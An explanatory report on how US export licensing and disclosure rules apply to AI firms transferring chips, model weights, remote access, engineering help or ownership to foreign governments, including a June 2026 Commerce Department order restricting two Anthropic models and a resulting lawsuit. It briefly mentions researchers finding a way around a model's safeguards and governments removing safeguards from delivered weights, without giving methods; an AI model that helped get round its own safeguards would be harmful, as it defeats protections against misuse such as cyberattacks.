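# Can licensing and disclosure rules govern what AI firms transfer to foreign governments?

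## What AI firms can transfer to a foreign government, and the two kinds of rule that apply

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Foreign governments buy from these firms, and a ministry may want a frontier model for its hospitals, tax office or army. Besides payment, some governments can offer things a firm may want, such as investment from a state fund, cheap electricity, or land where it can build a data centre quickly. In exchange, the firm might give the ministry chips, a copy of a model, an account on its servers, months of its engineers' time or a share in the company.

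Firms need a government licence for some of these transfers, must report others, and face neither requirement for the rest. US law matters most because most of the firms and chips fall under it. According to a July 2026 analysis in the National Law Review, the United States and China together account for roughly 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI development, and France's Mistral is the only company elsewhere that observers consistently describe as near the frontier. A ministry that wants the best models therefore has to look to the United States or China.

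### What the government holds afterwards

Advanced AI chips are the processors that train and run models. A state-owned company that buys chips and installs them in its own country can train a national model, run someone else's, or rent out the capacity. It does not need a frontier firm's model to do this. Developers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, built their K2 Think model on Qwen, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The seller cannot take the chips back, but it can still withhold future shipments, repairs and software updates. A firm keeps more control if it builds and operates the data centre abroad itself, because it then decides who can log in. The host government can still exert control over the building, the power supply and the local staff.

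Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. A government with the weights can copy them, retrain the model on its own data and remove the developer's safeguards. It can do so in secret, because no query passes through the developer's servers. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A private handover to one ministry gives fewer people access than publication does, but it is no easier to reverse. The firm could install the weights on locked hardware in the ministry's data centre, but it would keep control only while the lock held.

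With remote access, the firm keeps the model's weights. The ministry sends its questions over a network, usually through an application programming interface (API), and gets answers back. The firm can log the queries, refuse some of them and close the account the same day. It cannot recover the answers the ministry has already received, and there may be enough of them to train a cheaper imitation of the model, a technique known as distillation.

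Computing power can pass over a network in the same way. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. The provider can end the rental, but a customer who has trained a model on the chips may already have downloaded the finished weights and can keep using them. US regulators evidently had this in mind in January 2026 when they opened a path for sales of one class of Nvidia chip to China. They asked for commitments from cloud operators receiving the chips not to transfer the weights of models trained on them.

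Engineering help is harder to define. A firm's staff may adapt a model to the ministry's language and files, connect it to government databases, or teach local engineers to train and secure their own system. If the firm withdraws its staff, the local engineers keep what they have learned, and the ministry keeps the customised model if it holds the weights.

Ownership of an AI firm can also pass from its investors to a foreign state. A sovereign wealth fund that buys shares may receive votes, a board seat or a right to see internal plans, depending on the terms. The firm cannot withdraw those rights at will, because the fund keeps them until it sells its shares or the contract ends them. Export rules do not cover the purchase itself, since no chip or file crosses a border when shares change hands. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews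 some such purchases.

A deal may combine several of these, and the two sides will tend to want different combinations. An arrangement that the firm can revoke is safer for the firm and its home government but riskier for the buyer. President Macron of France expressed the buyer's concern at the G7 summit in June 2026, when he warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". That same month the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models. A ministry with this worry will ask for chips and weights instead of an account. It can also download a Chinese model, which the United States can't turn off, although the National Law Review pointed out that such a model brings its own risks and legal exposure.

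### Licensing and disclosure

A licensing rule forbids a transfer unless a government agency approves it first. A disclosure rule allows the transfer, or a relationship with a foreign government, but requires the firm to report it.

| | Licensing rule | Disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must do | Apply, describe the item, the recipient and the intended use, and wait | Report the transfer or the relationship |
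| When the rule acts | Before the transfer | Usually afterwards, or at fixed intervals |
| Who learns of the deal | The licensing agency and the agencies it consults | Whoever the duty names: a regulator, the legislature, investors or the public |
| Who can stop it | The agency, by refusing or by attaching conditions | Nobody under the duty itself; the reader of the report needs some other power, or has to rely on pressure |

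Shipping without a required licence makes the transfer itself illegal, whereas a firm that fails to make a required disclosure breaks the law without making the transfer unlawful. But disclosure rules can cover more than licensing rules, which have to specify an item and an act of transfer. A legislature can require firms to report a relationship in which nothing is shipped, such as a state fund's shareholding.

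How strict a licensing rule is depends on the agency's policy for reviewing applications. Under a presumption of denial, the agency refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. A presumption of approval is the reverse, and case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review for exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, on nine conditions. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list the remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

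Licensing also produces information, but that information goes to officials. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release would serve the national interest. The public therefore usually can't learn from the licensing system what a firm has sold to a foreign ministry.

Licensing and disclosure rules both applied to Nvidia's chip exports in 2025. On 9 April, the Commerce Department told Nvidia in a private letter that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. The department published nothing, but US securities law requires listed companies like Nvidia to tell investors about important events on Form 8-K. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge and filed the form, which is the only public record of the licence requirement, according to the National Law Review. A privately held company would not have had to file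 one.

Regulators also combine licensing and disclosure. A chip rule of November 2026 requires a licence for shipments to five countries but exempts recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the supplier sends the regulator monthly reports with detailed product information. Investors and the public do not see these reports.

Voluntary disclosure is weaker than either kind of rule, because a firm can decline to take part without breaking any rule. In Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, President Trump told several agencies to draw up a voluntary framework under which AI companies disclose their models to the government. The Congressional Research Service, which analyses policy for Congress, described the order's cybersecurity provisions in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models while stopping short of formal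 licensing.

### The US export-control system

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for most US licensing of AI technology. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the EAR and decides on licences.

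A supplier that wants to ship servers full of AI chips to a data centre abroad starts with the control number (ECCN), the code that places an item on the US control list. Advanced chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS can add and delete numbers. In January 2025 it created 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that BIS removed that number on 19 November 2026.

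The EAR also set licence requirements by destination, sorting countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Japan and Germany, and D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries before the November 2026 rule added five more.

The supplier then has to check where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, as well as the buyer's address. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May that the licence requirement for advanced chips also applies when the items are for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell a server containing these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, but not to sell the same server to a German-owned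 firm there.

An end-use control requires a licence because of how an item will be used or who will use it, whatever the item's place on the control list. Even a cleared item going to a cleared buyer can therefore need one. Since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explained that if a data centre later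 switches to a restricted use, the chips already in its racks can need a new authorisation.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export, even though nothing crosses a border. A firm that shows controlled chip-design data to a visiting ministry engineer in California has legally exported it to the engineer's country. BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by sending one company an "is-informed" letter that says a specified transfer now needs a licence. Nvidia received such a letter about its H20 chip.

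These rules apply more clearly to some transfers than to others. A chip or a file of weights is an item, but a service is not obviously one. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale read the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice, with an unclear basis in ECRA. Models raise the same difficulty. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that the regulations cover releasing a file or sending a dataset, but fit awkwardly with a model that answers prompts in real time, where the export might be the weights, the act of answering or the capability itself.

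On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The BIS (2026) announcement of the November rule accordingly uses the phrase "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *What's In A Name?*, noted that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, that agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations, and that only Congress can change the definition in statute. Searching recent federal documents for "artificial intelligence" alone may therefore miss relevant ones.

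### Country groups and type of regime

None of the tests above depends on whether the buyer is a democracy, so checking how closely the groups match that distinction requires a measure from outside export law. "Authoritarian" here means rated Not Free by Freedom House, a US research and advocacy organisation that scores countries every year on political rights and civil liberties and rates each one Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The choice of index affects borderline cases. Freedom House's 2025 edition rated India Partly Free, while V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, classed it that year as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds elections but does not meet the standard of a democracy.

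The overlap is greatest in group D:5. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney (2026), in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, counted 22 countries covered by the November 2026 rule. They include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and Freedom House rates those five Not Free. But countries are in D:5 because the State Department has put them under an arms embargo. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are also rated Not Free but are not in the group.

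Outside the embargoed countries, alliance and diversion risk explain the lists better. Diversion means passing a lawfully exported item to a user or use that the licence or rule does not allow. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners had nearly free access to chips, embargoed countries had none, and all others faced national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) pointed out that this middle tier grouped India, Israel and Poland with the UAE. Freedom House rated Israel and Poland Free. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

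In November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the chip-licence list, citing a heightened risk of diversion. This group is just as mixed. Freedom House's 2025 edition rated Brazil Free, Singapore Partly Free and Thailand Not Free, but chip exporters now need a licence for all three on the same terms. BIS also changed the UAE's country group in July 2026, although the UAE had not become a democracy.

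## Which transfers of models and know-how need a licence

Suppose a US frontier firm has agreed to give a foreign health ministry a copy of its best model. Before the firm sends it, its lawyers have to answer six questions in order: whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover the model, what its control number is, where it is going, who will use it, what they will use it for, and whether an exception applies. Exporters of machine parts answer the same questions, but some of them are poorly suited to model weights.

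### The exporter's test

The EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, along with some foreign-made goods that contain US parts or depend on US technology. An "item" is a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Published software and technology are outside the regulations. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so they are unpublished, and the firm must next check their control number.

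In 4E091, the control number BIS once gave to model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, while software is marked with a D. An item that matches no entry on the control list is classified as EAR99. Most ordinary goods are EAR99, and exporters can send them to most of the world without a licence.

An EAR99 item's destination usually doesn't trigger a licence requirement either, but US embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea cover nearly everything, including EAR99 items.

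An item that has passed so far may still need a licence under the next two questions, which concern who will receive it and how it will be used. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that can't receive specified items without a licence, and for many of them the requirement covers every item under the EAR. Some are government bodies, such as the public security bureau of China's Xinjiang region, which BIS listed in 2019. The end-use controls apply to any item that the exporter knows will go into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles, or to a military-intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

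An exporter checks for exceptions last, because they matter only if the transfer would otherwise need a licence. One exception covers some exports to government agencies of cooperating countries.

### Control number 4E091

For most of the EAR's history, the control list had no entry for model weights. BIS added one in 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. One H100 chip running continuously would need about 1,600 years to perform that many, and 20,000 of them would need about a month.

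BIS justified the control by citing intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Weights were the natural thing to control because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Weights are also easier to lose than chips, since stolen weights, BIS wrote, "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

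The control applied worldwide, so a firm needed authorisation to send covered weights even to an ally. Applications faced a presumption of denial. A companion provision extended the control to some weights that foreign developers produced abroad with US-controlled chips. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, describes an exception for weights sent to entities headquartered in allied and partner countries.

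Cloud companies also had obligations, because a foreign customer could train a covered model on rented US servers and then download the weights, which would be an export. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a provider might be aiding and abetting a violation in some such cases, and advised providers to ask whether the customer meant to export the model.

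BIS sought to control where the weights and the large chip clusters were physically located, and wrote that it was adding no restrictions on access through applications or APIs. A foreign ministry could therefore have continued to use a covered model over a network while the developer kept the weights in the United States.

None of this took practical effect. The rule was formally in force from 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it. The formal repeal took another eighteen months. In the meantime 4E091 remained in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster said it was unclear whether parts of the rule that repeated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

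When BIS removed the number on 19 November 2026, it also ended the provision on foreign-made weights and the exception for allied recipients (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS announced the rule as a measure on remote access to chips and servers and did not mention model weights.

### What governs closed weights now

Holland & Knight's list of the rule's main changes includes new controls on chips but no replacement for 4E091. Closed weights are still subject to the EAR if they are in the United States or of US origin. But the weights of a general-purpose model have no classification number of their own, so they most naturally fall into EAR99. An AI firm can then send them to most countries without a licence, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or the firm knows of a prohibited use.

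That conclusion is an inference from the structure of the regulations, and two things could make it wrong, the first of which is specialisation. Technology control numbers cover information required to develop or produce a particular listed item. A general model is not tied to any such item, but a model trained on unpublished missile-design data might be, and its weights could then fall under the same control number as the missile technology.

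The other is a letter from the Commerce Department. The department did not rely on 4E091 when it required licences for two Anthropic models in June 2026, although 4E091 was still in the regulations. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identified the legal grounds as a section of ECRA on emerging technologies and the EAR's military-intelligence rule. Both grounds remain available after the repeal. Mayer Brown added that BIS could publish a general control through 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet permanently placed on the list.

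So the present position is permissive but unstable, since one letter can end a firm's freedom to send its weights abroad.

The repeal gave foreign developers more certainty. A French company that trains a model in France on Nvidia chips no longer risks its weights falling under US jurisdiction through the 4E091 provision.

### Why published weights fall outside

Information counts as published under the EAR once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting a file on a website that anyone can visit is enough. A file doesn't qualify if customers must promise not to pass it on, no matter how many customers can download it.

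BIS applied this principle even in its most restrictive AI rule, issued in January 2025, which said that exporters would need no licence for open weights, "consistent with its general practice". A developer would therefore have needed permission to give a closed model to one allied ministry, but could have posted the same weights online for any government to download without permission.

There is a practical case for excluding copies made after publication, because a licence depends on an exporter who can check the recipient, and nobody can check everyone who receives a file that is already on thousands of computers. That reasoning does not cover the original decision to publish, when one identifiable company still holds the only copy. Under the EAR, a developer can generally make that decision alone.

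Frontier firms refrain from publishing their models mainly for commercial reasons, because a company that sells access to a model loses much of its revenue if customers can run the model themselves. This restraint is weaker for firms such as Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, and US law has little control over their releases.

### Why remote access was not an export

In a January 2009 letter to a company asking about cloud computing, BIS first advised that computing capacity falls outside the EAR. BIS (2009) added that the provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

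The letter also covered output that a foreign customer generates on US servers and takes home. The provider is normally not the exporter of that output, because the customer receives the main benefit. The customer is not the exporter either, since the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. By this reasoning, a foreign ministry could train a model on rented US servers and download the weights without anyone being responsible for a licence. The 2025 guidance to cloud companies would have narrowed this gap, but 4E091, on which it depended, is gone.

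BIS qualified its answer by saying that software the provider sends to the customer can be an export, as can unpublished manuals, instructions or consulting that teach the customer to use the service. Separate restrictions on helping with weapons also apply to services, even if nothing crosses a border.

A second opinion, dated 11 January 2011, dealt with foreign nationals who work for cloud companies as system administrators and may see customers' controlled data. BIS said that a provider makes no deemed export when these employees see the data, as long as the provider is not the data's exporter. In *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), Export Law Blog was unimpressed and found "no clear victor" in either of BIS's opinions on cloud computing.

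The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) is the opinion closest to the way ministries use AI models. A company had asked BIS whether foreign governments could run certain encryption products in the cloud without downloading them. Delivering those products to many government users would have required a licence. BIS replied that a foreign user who sends data to a US server and receives processed data back has not received the software, so there was no export and "no basis for a license requirement". The same held if the company had lawfully exported the software to a non-government host abroad, because a government's use of it there was not a re-export.

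DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing just after this opinion, thought it answered the remaining questions about how online software companies could serve foreign customers without export authorisation. Industry relied on the three letters for more than a decade, and Mayer Brown noted in mid-2026 that they were still on the BIS website.

It is less certain how well the three opinions fit a frontier model. In the 2009 case, the customer supplied the data and the provider could not see which application was running. An AI firm, by contrast, supplies the model, can read the prompts and sends back text that the customer could not have written alone. BIS conceded in 2014 that there "may be export of technology" even without an export of software. If a model gives a foreign engineer unpublished instructions for making a controlled component, the answer may be a transfer of technology. None of the three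 opinions settles who would be responsible for that transfer.

The government has since moved away from its earlier position in two cases. In the Anthropic letter, the Commerce Department treated API access as a "release" that it could control. Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the November 2026 rule on data centres materially narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it. The three opinions are still the best guide for a model that runs in the United States and belongs to a firm that has not received such a letter.

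### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill, the House's *Remote Access Security Act*, that would replace this patchwork with explicit authority. It would amend ECRA so that Commerce could regulate remote access as well as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an item under US jurisdiction that is located elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

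The bill would let BIS write licensing rules for remote access, but would not itself require any licences. It would extend ECRA's penalties to people who break those rules. Its definition of remote access covers negligent as well as deliberate access, but the bill does not change the standard of intent for criminal liability. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules, in classified briefings where necessary, but would not need their approval.

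The text applies to "items", which include software and technology as well as chips, though lawmakers had Chinese companies' use of rented chips in mind. BIS could plausibly use the new power to require a licence for a ministry's API access to a closed model, on the theory that each prompt uses weights stored in the United States.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) named two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate version. It also warned of disruption for cloud companies, which built their compliance systems assuming that computing power is not an export. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, when ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal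 Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relayed a CNBC report that Nvidia had been warning customers about their legal exposure under the bill. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

Mayer Brown read the bill as a legislative judgement that BIS needs more authority to control remote access. WilmerHale pointed out that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently on the same premise, before issuing the November rule without it. This is awkward for the agency but not decisive, because courts give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, and an agency may ask for clearer authority while believing it already has enough. The wording of ECRA and the 2009 opinion are stronger reasons to doubt BIS's authority.

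### Know-how

Engineers can transfer a capability by teaching, without sending any weights. The EAR treat unpublished instruction as technology, so the exporter's test applies to it as it would to a file. The regulations cover a firm's private training methods but not those it has already described in public papers. Even the private methods need a licence for most destinations only if they match a control number, as unpublished designs for an advanced chip might. A firm can therefore probably send a team to help most civilian ministries build a national model without applying to BIS for a licence.

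Teaching the ministry's engineers in California instead makes little difference under the deemed-export rule. The firm needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the engineers' most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency would require one. The rule does not cover compiled software, so merely letting a visitor use a finished program is not a deemed export.

A different rule restricts people instead of items. It applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to support certain weapons programmes abroad and, since 2021, to support military-intelligence services in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes any contract or service that the person knows may help those agencies. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing, so a firm can't protect itself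 by declining to ask.

The US-person rule closes part of the gap that the cloud opinions left. BIS stated in 2009 that the rule, which then covered only weapons programmes, could apply to a service that was not subject to the EAR. By the same reasoning, an American firm that knowingly gives Chinese military intelligence an API account needs a licence even though it exports nothing. Chinese military intelligence can freely download published weights, but an American engineer needs a licence to set them up for it.

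The list of countries is too narrow for anyone concerned with authoritarian governments generally, since it omits Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A civilian secret police force also doesn't count as a military-intelligence service, so work for one needs a licence only if something else triggers the requirement, such as an Entity List entry.

Military work can fall under a second licensing system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. The ITAR cover the weapons and related items on the US Munitions List. They also control "defense services", which include helping foreigners to design, modify, operate or use an item on that list, training foreign military units, and giving military advice. A firm normally needs an agreement approved by the State Department before it provides these services.

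A contract is not a defense service just because the customer is a military. Adapting a model to sort a defence ministry's pension files, for example, involves no listed weapon and no military training. But engineers who tune the model to pick out targets in images from an armed drone on the Munitions List are helping a foreign force use a weapon, and the customised software may also be subject to the ITAR. A planning assistant for a general staff falls between these cases. It need not connect to any weapon, but the firm may train officers or advise on operations, so a careful firm would ask the State Department before signing.

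Relying on published material gives companies less protection under the ITAR than under the EAR. Assistance can be a defense service even if it relies only on public information, so a US company needs approval to adapt freely downloadable weights to a foreign missile system.

### One capability by four routes

The health ministry can get the same model in four ways. The firm can deliver the weights, offer access from servers in the United States, run the model in a data centre in the ministry's country, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The table gives the likely outcome on 1 December 2026 for ministries in Germany, the UAE and China. These outcomes apply to a general-purpose US model, a ministry that is not on the Entity List, no known prohibited use, and a firm that has received no letter from the Commerce Department. The entries for weights depend on the inference that weights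 are now EAR99.

| Route | Germany | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights delivered | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| Access from US servers | No licence under the cloud opinions | No licence under the cloud opinions | No licence under the cloud opinions |
| Model hosted by the firm in a local data centre | Probably none for the weights; usually none for the chips | Probably none for the weights; licence for new chips unless all parties are preapproved | Probably none for the weights; licence for new chips |
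| Weights published | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

The most surprising entry is that delivering closed weights to a Chinese ministry needs no licence. The US arms embargo on China does not cover all trade, and US companies send China many EAR99 goods without a licence. In Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which are also under arms embargoes, the wider US embargoes would block delivery, and Treasury sanctions could block the online service as well. Few firms would rely on the Chinese result, since Commerce could send a letter requiring a licence before the weights were delivered. Company policy can also be stricter than the law. OpenAI, for example, chose to start blocking API traffic from China in July 2024.

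If BIS had enforced 4E091 and the model had been above the threshold, delivery to the German ministry might have qualified for the exception for allied recipients, while delivery to the Emirati and Chinese ministries would have faced a presumption of denial. The entries for network access and published weights would not have changed.

Whether local hosting needs a licence depends on the chips. Holland & Knight reports that shipments of advanced chips to the UAE now need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. A firm that rents servers already there may have no chips to export. Sending a copy of the weights to its own staff abroad is still an export, but it probably needs no licence. By the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, the ministry receives no software when it logs in. But if the ministry owns the servers and can copy the weights, the firm has delivered them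 to the ministry.

Whether a transfer needs a licence depends more on the customer than on the route. If the customer is China's military-intelligence service instead of the health ministry, the firm needs a licence to deliver closed weights, provide an account or host the model. Only downloading published weights still needs no licence. The same restriction would not apply to the UAE's military intelligence, because the UAE is not on the list of countries it covers. If either service wanted the model built into a listed weapon, the firm would need approval from the State Department, which refuses it for China as a matter of policy.

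## The June 2026 order that put two Anthropic models under licence

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic could then serve foreign customers from its own servers without a licence, because BIS was not enforcing its control on model weights and, under the older view, remote access was not an export. Three days later the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing a licence requirement on both models.

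### From the first letter to the return of access

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon, reported that chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

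Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. His central demand was that Anthropic obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

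The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed online.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list held more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*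 (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5, the version built for the public, in place. As a result, nobody outside Anthropic had Fable 5 for four days, while selected users had Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had withdrawn the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

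Anthropic described different access for the two models, although news reports of the lifting often treat them alike, which suggests that all earlier users regained both. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, Anthropic promised Fable 5 to users worldwide from 1 July, but it had restored Mythos 5 only to "a set of US organizations". The licence requirement had gone by then, but the company was still coordinating with the government about access for the other American and foreign partners in Glasswing. A one-line update on 1 July adds that access to both models "is now restored", without specifying for whom. For Mythos 5, that cannot mean the general public, which never had it. The safest reading is that Fable 5 returned for everyone and Mythos 5 for the approved US organisations, and that the foreign partners were still waiting when Anthropic last gave details.

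The public learned of the original order from Anthropic and from journalists. Unlike Nvidia in 2025, Anthropic was not publicly listed and so did not have to tell investors, although it had filed confidentially for a share offering. If it had stayed silent and nobody had leaked the letter, customers would have known only that two products had disappeared.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of ECRA and lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

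Both provisions concern exports and transfers, but neither establishes that giving someone access to a model is an export. That is the main objection in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The department needed the deemed-export rule to reach foreign nationals inside the United States, and that rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

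Section 744.22 deals with the intelligence services of particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadian programmers and British government researchers. In an analysis on Mondaq, Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Lutnick also did not name an item that the models help people to develop, produce or use, which the EAR's definition of technology requires.

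Section 4817 has no list of countries, but the power applies only to technologies that an interagency process has identified. The statute requires that process to include a period for public comment. The government would have had to show that the process already covered models of this kind.

The government still has a respectable case for part of the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The paper suggested that a model's answers might themselves be technology. If Mythos 5 tells a user how to build controlled software for cyberattacks, the answer is information necessary to develop a controlled item, and Anthropic has plainly released it to the user. This argument avoids the problem that the weights never leave the company's servers.

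Commerce could also argue that access amounts to release because a rival could imitate the model through distillation. A rule confined to Chinese and Russian users, rather than applied worldwide, would miss some of the risk, because a foreign intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of a risk some factual basis. Section 4817 expressly allows an interim control to take the form of informing a person of a licence requirement, so using a private letter was not in itself improper.

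The argument about answers is the strongest of these, but it supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also targeted the models, without mentioning particular kinds of output. The distillation argument is weaker because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so it justifies limiting bulk use better than it justifies locking out a single developer in Canada.

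The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since showing someone unpublished weights probably is a release of technology. Yet on 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement. Foreign customers outside the approved organisations still had no access, although the legal case for excluding them was weaker.

### The lawsuit

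Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

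Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA allows and that no control classification covered access to a model in the cloud. Legion would have faced a high procedural barrier, because ECRA exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

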